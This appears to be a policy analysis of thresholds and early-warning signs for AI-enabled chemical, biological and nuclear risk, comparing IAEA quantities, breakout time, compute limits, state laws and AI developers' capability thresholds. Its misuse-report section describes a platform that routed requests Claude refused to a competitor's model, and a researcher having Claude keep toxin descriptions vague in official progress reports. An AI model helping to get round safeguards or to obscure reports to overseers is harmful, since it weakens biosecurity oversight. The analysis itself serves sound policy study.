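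Monitoring has grown faster than the model's ordinary upgrades might suggest. Parada and colleagues report that the IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017, 1,951 in 2019 and 1,768 in 2023. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports more than 2,800 images for 2025, alongside nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks and nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. The number of images grew in bursts, as the model assumes, but it rose fivefold in eight years, while *D* gains only 18% in ten. Detection does not improve in proportion to the number of images, nor does concealment improve in proportion to advances in AI, yet the model treats the two sides differently.

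Research on nuclear tests gives another reason to expect detection to improve. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes a way to check the size of very small tests from the radiation they leave behind. It argues that countries can close gaps in verification over time, citing the 1997 agreement that extended the IAEA's access to undeclared sites after the Iraqi discoveries. Allison and Herzog use the same episode to show that improvement comes only after a crisis. Both readings fit the episode, but the six years between the discovery and the agreement would be a long delay in any of the faster scenarios.

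### When inspectors cannot get in

Detection can depend more on access than on technology. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the visit never took place. In a confidential report from November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network that had been among the targets.

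Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. At a meeting of the IAEA's board that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Software that reviews camera footage is useless without working cameras, and satellite images show little of what happens in a tunnel.

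In Allison and Herzog's model, *D* can only rise. But a country that shuts inspectors out lowers it, at least for that country, and the effect could be large. If *D* started ten points lower in the slow scenario, concealment would overtake detection after 4.8 years instead of 6.3, and the expected number of undetected attempts would rise from 0.17 to about 0.23, without any change in technology.

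## What thresholds have been set, and what do they measure?

An inspector who gets into an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium there. Other thresholds depend on quantities that are harder to observe. The newest ones, which AI developers write for their own models, are defined mostly in words rather than numbers.

| Quantity | What someone observes | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
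| Nuclear material | Kilograms of plutonium or uranium | The IAEA | Questions, and perhaps a report to the UN Security Council |
| Breakout time | Stocks and machines, from which analysts calculate a time | Each government for itself | No fixed response |
| Chemicals | Amounts that a plant makes or uses | Operators and governments, subject to inspection | Declarations and inspections |
| Computing power | Operations needed to train a model | The developer | Reports to the government |
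| Harm | Deaths, injuries and damage, usually as a forecast | The developer, and later perhaps a court | Published plans, and fines for breaking them |
| Capability | Test scores and experts' ratings | The developer | Safeguards, or a delayed release |

### Nuclear material and breakout time

The IAEA (2022) plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for an explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. According to the definition reproduced in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, these figures should not be confused with critical masses, because they allow for unavoidable losses in processing.

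The IAEA had to choose those numbers, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a weapon with less material. But now that the numbers are set, two inspectors with good instruments should agree on whether 8 kg is missing, within the limits of measurement. Those limits are known but can be wide. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent checks.

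The IAEA has goals for time as well as quantity. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes its rule that detection should take about as long as a country would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The rule assumes that the country has already built the facilities, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts. This gives goals of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is the weakest, because the IAEA estimates that converting metal into bomb components takes only days, so inspectors could meet the goal and still detect the diversion too late.

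Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts calculate it from the country's uranium stocks and the number and quality of its centrifuges. If a country needs 25 units of weapons-grade uranium and its plant can make 5 a month from scratch, its breakout time is five months. Doubling the number of centrifuges cuts that to two and a half months. If the country has also stockpiled uranium with four-fifths of the enrichment work already done, the time falls to about two weeks.

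The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted a breakout time of at least a year. To achieve this, they set limits that inspectors could check, including about 5,000 working centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. In July 2024, long after the United States had left the deal, its secretary of state put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Inspectors now cannot visit the bombed sites, so outsiders have to guess at the figures needed to calculate it. Breakout time also doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself. No treaty specifies what happens when breakout time falls below a certain level, so each government decides what is too short.

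### Declared amounts of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in any amount. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one. The treaty's numerical thresholds mainly determine which plants a government must declare to the OPCW and which ones inspectors may routinely visit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, according to their danger and their legitimate uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals in the first schedule, which includes nerve agents, and only for purposes such as research and protection. Plants that handle chemicals in the second schedule must declare them if the yearly amount exceeds 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. For the third schedule, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

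Operators count the tonnage, governments pass on the results, and the OPCW inspects some of the plants. This suits an industry where most chemical companies want to follow the rules, but it does little about a small group working in secret, which would probably stay far below 30 tonnes and would not declare a larger amount.

### Computing power

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold based on the number of operations used to train an AI model, which developers can count. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and include the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

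A developer can calculate a training run's total operations before it starts. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or about a third of the general limit.

This number is only loosely related to what a model can do. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations will need about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and its developer will no longer have to report it. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold for biological models, but officials could conclude from this only that it was large, not whether it was dangerous.

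President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same 10^26 figure to determine which models it covers.

### Deaths and dollars

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

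Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, including those from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Developers choose the capability thresholds in their own frameworks.

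New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a slightly different threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments made the act largely match California's.

Deaths and dollar losses are fairly easy to count after a disaster, but a developer has to forecast them beforehand, and the definition doesn't specify a probability for "material". A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and a critic who puts it at one in a hundred could both believe they were applying the definition correctly.

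Proposals also differ on how much harm should count. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, sets the threshold at a substantial likelihood of $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial likelihood of $100 billion. Those figures are ten and a hundred times California's. Karnofsky sets the threshold high because the safeguards are expensive and delaying a useful AI model withholds its benefits.

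### Capability thresholds

Karnofsky proposes six tripwires, which are AI capabilities that should trigger strong safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. An AI model would cross the first if it could advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, and the second if it could help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons than before. The other four cover persuasion, cyber operations and AI research.

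Karnofsky found that the thresholds in the 2024 frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic left a lot of room for interpretation, and that the companies' tests were much easier than the capabilities they were meant to detect. Such tests are useful only while models fail them, since a pass doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon in question. If the model passed, its developer should assume a strong possibility that it had crossed the threshold, because no better test would be available.

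The companies have since rewritten their thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has High and Critical levels. The table also includes Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Amazon's from February 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help must achieve | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a known chemical or biological weapon, and deploying it | No stated baseline |
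| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a new weapon | Recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process through connected equipment | No stated baseline |
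| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Reference scenarios |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |

OpenAI's fixed date keeps the baseline from rising over time, which Amazon's wording allows. But it also makes testing harder, because it's hard to find volunteers in 2026 who can work as if AI chatbots did not exist.

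Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that turning this phrase into a number takes many decisions. For three of the four weapon classes, it defines a non-expert as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has no degree in the subject. The comparison group gets a search engine. The attack must aim to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to acquire and transfer material. Experts score the participants' written plans without knowing who used the model.

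The model's help counts as material if it raises at least one score by a tenth of the scale or more and the rise is statistically significant at the 5% level. Both conditions must hold for people who plan from scratch and for people who improve an existing plan. For an overall finding of uplift, the model must pass further tests, including one based on how often real attempts have succeeded. Amazon has since applied these rules in a trial with people.

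Each choice is defensible, but other choices would also have been reasonable. A tenth of a scale from 0 to 100% is ten percentage points, so a model that raised the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack from 2% to 11% would fall short on that measure, although the chance would have risen more than fivefold. A model that raised it from 60% to 70% could qualify. A smaller study would also be less likely to find that the same model crossed the threshold, because small samples rarely produce statistically significant results. The finding therefore depends partly on the number of participants, unlike a physical measurement such as the weight of a piece of plutonium.

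Few companies have published this much detail. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept.

To score well, a company would have to state both a probability and a severity, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of more than 1,000 deaths. It would also have to link a measurable sign of danger to a measurable standard of protection. For example, if a model scored above a set mark, its filters would have to stop a stated share of misuse attempts. The evaluators mostly found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

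The evaluators took their ideal framework from an earlier paper led by one of them, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the standard is partly within reach. The same company would score only 39% on risk analysis, the part that includes thresholds, which suggests that companies cannot fix their thresholds just by copying one another.

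Most frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. This vagueness matters more when the company that wrote the framework also interprets it, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

### When a developer cannot rule out a crossing

In precautionary activation, a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early case. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require "ASL-3" safeguards, so the company released it with those safeguards. Two months later, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated that product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a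 novice cause severe biological harm.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that waits for proof would leave the safeguards off, while one that acts unless it can get the chance below 5% would turn them on. The second policy makes sense when a missed crossing could kill thousands of people and a false alarm mainly inconveniences legitimate researchers. But a company using that policy has to specify how sure it must be that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure.

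Precaution can also reduce the effort put into measurement. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. This saves work on a question that would not change the company's decision, but outsiders learn less about how far each new model exceeds the threshold.

The safeguards must also operate everywhere the developer intends. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company has also had to keep its filters from blocking too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks on that model by about 85% the same month.

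### The judgements in autumn 2026

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it admits it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. Because it had already treated weaker models as if they did, it gives more capable ones the same safeguards, including real-time filters, controls on who can bypass them, and security against model theft. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible".

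Anthropic sets numerical marks for some of the evidence on CB-1. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology design tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, short of the ten out of ten that Anthropic requires for even its "low concern" mark. From the full set of results, Anthropic concluded only that the model may have crossed CB-1.

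CB-2 depends more on expert judgement. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, overstated what its designs could do and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

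MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted that the decision relied heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human labour. It said the newest automated test for CB-2 was introduced in May 2026.

Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below CB-2. Relying on a modest difference from the previous model is reasonable for one release, but such differences can add up over several.

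In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell whether 15 days is close to the threshold.

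The CB-2 threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", until Anthropic rewrote it to require that a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That description seems closer to the old wording than to the new one, so the revision may have affected the result of the assessment.

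Anthropic also handled its doubts differently at the two thresholds. It assumed that CB-1 had been crossed, whereas it concluded that CB-2 had not been but still restricted help with dual-use biology research. Users may notice little difference between required and voluntary safeguards, but a company can withdraw voluntary ones without reversing a judgement about whether a threshold has been crossed.

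Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* quotes Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled biological attacks, as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This is compatible with Anthropic's position only if Guerra did not have CB-1 in mind, or if models have not really crossed it.

### Does any threshold cover a combination?

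Some thresholds cover combined technologies because they don't depend on the technology used. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity whether a country made it with 1950s methods or with AI and 3D printers. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that "materially contributes" to a disaster, so it can apply when other tools are also involved. But the law does not specify which other tools a developer should consider when assessing the risk.

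The computing limits in Biden's order applied to each model separately. Someone could have combined a general model trained with just under 10^26 operations and a biological model trained with just under 10^23, and the limits would not have required either developer to report anything.

Capability thresholds come closer to covering combinations of technologies. OpenAI's Critical level explicitly includes a model connected to equipment that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. The product OpenAI treated as High in July 2025 also combined a research system with a web browser, a terminal for running code, and outside data sources, and OpenAI applied the label to the whole launch. A developer can label a combination it builds and sells this way, but it has much less control over what customers later connect to its model.

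Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model. Such a team might well have specialised design tools and an automated laboratory, though the definition does not list them. If a model could replace a leading specialist only when the team also had a particular design tool, Anthropic's assessment would depend on whether its testers had supplied that tool. Amazon gives its comparison group a search engine and assesses the four weapon classes separately, so its test measures what one model adds to ordinary research. For his tripwires, Karnofsky assumes an AI that works like a remote employee, without physical presence. Remote employees can now send instructions to a cloud laboratory, which makes this simplification less sensible than it was in 2024.

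Researchers have also proposed if-then rules for biological design tools, which would set thresholds for more of the individual technologies. Setting a threshold for the combination would require someone to test one company's language model with another company's design tool and a third company's laboratory. No developer can require the others to cooperate, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes anyone responsible for this testing.

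## Which signs could warn that a threshold is near?

A good warning sign appears early enough for people to respond, is observable, seldom gives false alarms, and is hard for the people it concerns to hide or fake. Few signs meet all four criteria. Advances in ordinary science come earliest, but they happen constantly and most lead to nothing harmful. An order for a dangerous DNA sequence is a much more specific sign, but little time may remain once someone places one.

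Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, gives an example of a clear sign. In 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unusual rise, so Panjabi advised waiting.

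A virus spreading steadily between people is an observable, specific sign that is very hard to fake, but it appears late, when a pandemic may already have begun. Preventing an attack, rather than only responding to one, requires earlier signs, which are less conclusive.

| Sign | When it moves | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on technical bottlenecks | Often years ahead | Anyone who reads the literature | Most progress is harmless |
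| Training data | Before a model exists | Anyone, if the data are public | The delay before someone uses the data is unknown |
| Scores for biological tools | When a tool appears | Assessors | Scores for single tools can miss combinations |
| Cost and time of laboratory work | Before an attempt | Anyone who measures them | Few people measure them |
| Purchases | During an attempt | Each supplier, for its own orders | Buyers can split or disguise orders |
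| Organisation and intent | Early for amateurs, late for states | Intelligence agencies, sometimes | Innocent explanations are common |
| Misuse of AI models | During the work | The AI company | Users can switch to another model |
| Expert forecasts | When experts learn something new | Anyone, if published | Nobody can check them quickly |

### Technical bottlenecks and training data

The US National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), written for the Defense Department, judges each possible misuse by how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the actors would need, and how far others could mitigate the harm. The report also lists the obstacles that held back each misuse at the time and the developments that might remove them.

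For example, engineers knew little about designing new metabolic pathways, so one development to watch for was learning to build pathways from unrelated organisms. Engineering yeast to make the cancer drug vinblastine was such an advance. Someone following the list would have been right to note it because it reduced the obstacle, even though the researchers were making a medicine.

Progress on a bottleneck is a good early sign because scientists usually want to publish when they overcome one. The committee also marked the developments it expected commercial demand to drive, which will probably arrive whatever biodefence agencies do. But it called the exact timing impossible to predict, partly because technologies from outside synthetic biology could speed up progress. A National Academies workshop on the report named gene therapy, nanotechnology and automation, so people who watch only synthetic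 biology could miss an important advance. The list also doesn't specify how much progress on a bottleneck should cause concern or how to respond.

Seven years later, in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), another committee proposed watching the data that AI models learn from. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 publicly available protein structures that scientists first had to determine by experiment. The committee therefore considered good data a leading indicator of new AI capabilities. It recommended if-then rules: if someone collects dataset X, monitor for capability Y, and if a model acquires Y, watch for output Z. Under one rule, if researchers find clear links between viral sequences and virulence, agencies should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence.

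Only public data are easy to monitor, and a company or government can collect its own in private. The committee also wanted the United States to make collecting AI-ready biological data a national research priority. American agencies would then repeatedly trigger their own warning indicator, for good reasons. That is tolerable if the first response is only closer monitoring, which costs little and restricts nobody.

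It is unclear how much warning the data would give. The committee found no AI tool that could design a virus from scratch, and knew of no dataset suitable for training one. The following year, *Science* published the bacteriophage study described earlier, which used models trained on more than two million genomes. These findings don't quite conflict, because the team used a known virus as a template and the committee was mainly worried about viruses that could cause epidemics. But genetic sequences were among the few kinds of biological data that the committee considered plentiful, so the early sign was already present, and nobody could tell from it when a working design would follow.

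The same study shows why the wording of a rule matters. Another of the committee's rules calls for an assessment of weapons risk if AI models "could predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. In the study, 16 of nearly 300 designs worked. One reader could conclude that this crosses the threshold, while another could conclude that it doesn't because about 95% of the designs failed. A rule that specified a minimum success rate would have settled the matter.

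### Scores for biological tools

Once a developer releases a tool, assessors can examine the tool itself. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND's European arm found 1,131 AI tools for biology and scored 57 of the most advanced on maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 need no immediate action.

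More than 60% of the tools in the highest category were open source, and Zakaria points out that nobody can recall a tool after an open release. A red score comes too late to keep those tools out of circulation, but DNA suppliers and laboratories can still use it to decide what to prepare for.

Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so an index like this soon goes out of date. RAND is now building an observatory to update it continuously and issue early-warning signals, with summaries for the public and more detailed assessments for governments. RAND eventually wants automated web searches to find new tools in near-real time, with a language model sorting them for expert review. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk. The calculator should help conscientious developers, but it would be easy to game, and RAND does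 not intend the result as a safety certificate.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. The obvious reason is that a public list of the most dangerous tools would also help people looking for them. But without the list, outside scientists can't check whether the scores make sense.

A more basic limitation is that the index scores tools one at a time. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a design tool to a general-purpose AI model that can plan and reason, or builds it into an automated system. A tool could keep an amber score for two years while language models become good enough to run it for a beginner. To catch this, assessors would have to rescore even unchanged tools whenever general-purpose models improved.

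### The cost of laboratory work and what people buy

Falling costs could be a sign that physical work is becoming less of an obstacle, but the prices usually quoted are poor guides. Suppose one attempt at a harmless procedure takes $1,000 of materials and $9,000 of labour and equipment, and one attempt in ten works. Each success costs $100,000 on average. If materials become 90% cheaper, that falls only to $91,000. If prices stay the same but better advice doubles the success rate, it falls to $50,000.

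A better indicator would be the total cost and time per success, measured every year on the same harmless procedure with people of similar training. The work would be slow and fairly dull, which may be why the main proposals don't include such a series. But the measure would be hard to manipulate, and it would reflect the combined help from AI, automation and cheaper materials. Panjabi is watching for something similar, proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that governance frameworks lack the "situational awareness" to keep pace with rapidly falling technical barriers.

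Purchases come later in the threat chain and are more specific signs. Another sign Panjabi lists is someone ordering an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or running it through an automated laboratory. To detect this, he says, governments would need watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems.

Suppliers can report suspicious orders only if they screen for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify both the customer and the sequence. The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, who include most of the people that screening should catch. Earlier that year, a group of scientists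 and companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone.

Advances in AI could also make this sign less reliable. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that AI could design sequences of concern that current screening tools would miss. The number of orders flagged as suspicious might then fall just as the danger rose.

Buyers can hide purchases by splitting them up, without any new technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude models to buy goods with civilian and military uses through intermediaries in China. The goods were conventional, such as sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew. Each request for quotes, tender document and supplier search looked mundane on its own. Anthropic could see the pattern because one account had handled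 all of them, whereas each supplier would have seen only its own part.

### Organisation and intent

Intent is hard to use as a warning sign because people can hide it well. Anthropic observes that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated. Skilled users can present nearly any biological project as vaccine or drug research, and some may sincerely believe that it is. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Knowing those researchers' intentions would have revealed little about the programme's purpose.

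Capability can also come before intent. A vaccine laboratory may have the staff, equipment and AI tools to do serious harm without anyone there wanting to. If a new government or a single employee later decides to cause harm, the capability is available at once, and anyone who waited for signs of intent would have almost no warning. For amateurs, intent usually comes first. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, wanted biological weapons for years without managing to make one that worked. So intent can be an early sign for amateurs, but for states and trained specialists it often comes last.

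Capability alone doesn't justify treating a laboratory as a threat. The 2025 National Academies report recommends distinguishing capability from intent so that governments don't restrict biological research unnecessarily. Capability indicates how much harm a laboratory could do if its purpose changed, and is most useful for deciding where to put safeguards that also protect against accidents and theft.

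### What misuse reports can reveal

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which most governments can't. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people may have misused its platform to develop biological weapons. Its five cases, mentioned earlier, involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In one case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the application named civilian researchers who were going to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models. The platform's developer had added a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts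 in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

In another case, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had a Claude model draft an entire grant application on viral genes in about an hour. The filter let this through because the application was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or enhance the function being removed. In a third case, a researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of toxins vague in official progress reports.

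Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called its examples "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He says in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that the evidence can't establish what relationship, if any, the work had to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researchers' publication records, institutions and funding, and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme in the country concerned.

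Koblentz also considers the users' efforts to hide ambiguous. Secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but Anthropic does not offer its models in these countries, so an ordinary scientist who wants the best tools also has to hide. Suppose such countries have 1,000 research groups, and ten do weapons work. All ten disguise their location, and so do 300 of the other 990. About 3% of the 310 groups that hide would then do weapons work, compared with 1% of all the groups, so hiding is only weak evidence. Military ties are ambiguous too, because armed forces, including the American one, pay for research on diseases that threaten their troops.

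Koblentz's caution seems right about each of the five cases, but such cases may be more useful as indicators when studied as a group. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. If the company repeated that search every few months with the same method, changes in the number and type of projects would be more informative than any single case. A rise in the number of published cases would not be enough, because the company might simply have become better at finding them.

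The count could also fall even if the risk has not, because Anthropic can't see users who move to a model with weaker safeguards or run one on their own computers. Publication is voluntary and slow. Anthropic dealt with most of these accounts in May, and the public heard about them in September.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Before September 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could have learned about these cases from the published record, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that there weren't any. The literature may contain no sign of a dangerous capability because nobody has it, because nobody has tested for it, or because someone tried, failed and saw no point in publishing. A responsible scientist may also have succeeded and kept quiet, or a government may have classified the work.

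A sudden drop in published research can also be a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. His inference would not have worked in a field where few people had ever published.

Finding no published results also becomes less reassuring as scientists become more careful about what they publish. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capability exists and, if it does, a 40% chance that someone has published it. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that it exists to about 38%. If stricter rules on sensitive results cut the chance of publication to 10%, finding nothing lowers that probability only to 47%. The rules may well be worth having, but they make monitoring publications much less useful, so governments would need another way to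 learn what researchers have found.

### Expert forecasts

Forecasts can turn ambiguous signs into a probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. It asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

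The virology scores that Moulange cites suggest that the best models have since passed that test. The conditional forecast is useful here because the experts committed beforehand to treating a particular test result as serious, which makes the result harder to explain away. But they were answering a hypothetical question, and some may now think that the test was easier than it sounded.

Nobody can check these forecasts in a reasonable time. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without one would barely favour the lower estimate, even though the higher one is five times as large. Forecasters also learn from the same tests, papers and misuse reports as everyone else, so a forecast that rises after a widely reported result should not count as a second, independent warning.

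The survey may be more useful for choosing responses. It also asked about scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to do the laboratory work needed to make a known virus. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that two sets of measures together brought the predicted risk close to its original level in both scenarios. The first required the most advanced models to be proprietary and to have safeguards against users who try to bypass their restrictions. In the second, major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The November policy covers only part of the second set, and only in the United States.

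### Combining several signs into one

No sign is good enough alone, so an obvious remedy is to combine several into one score. The usual method, averaging, can be badly misleading for a threat chain.

Suppose researchers use a harmless stand-in to measure four steps that must all succeed. Each step's score is the share of people who complete it among those who completed the earlier ones. The scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.70, and their product, the chance of completing the whole chain, is about 0.07. Then suppose a new technology raises the last score to 0.5.

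| Way of combining | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.80 | Up by a seventh |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.5 | Fivefold |
| Product | 0.073 | 0.365 | Fivefold |

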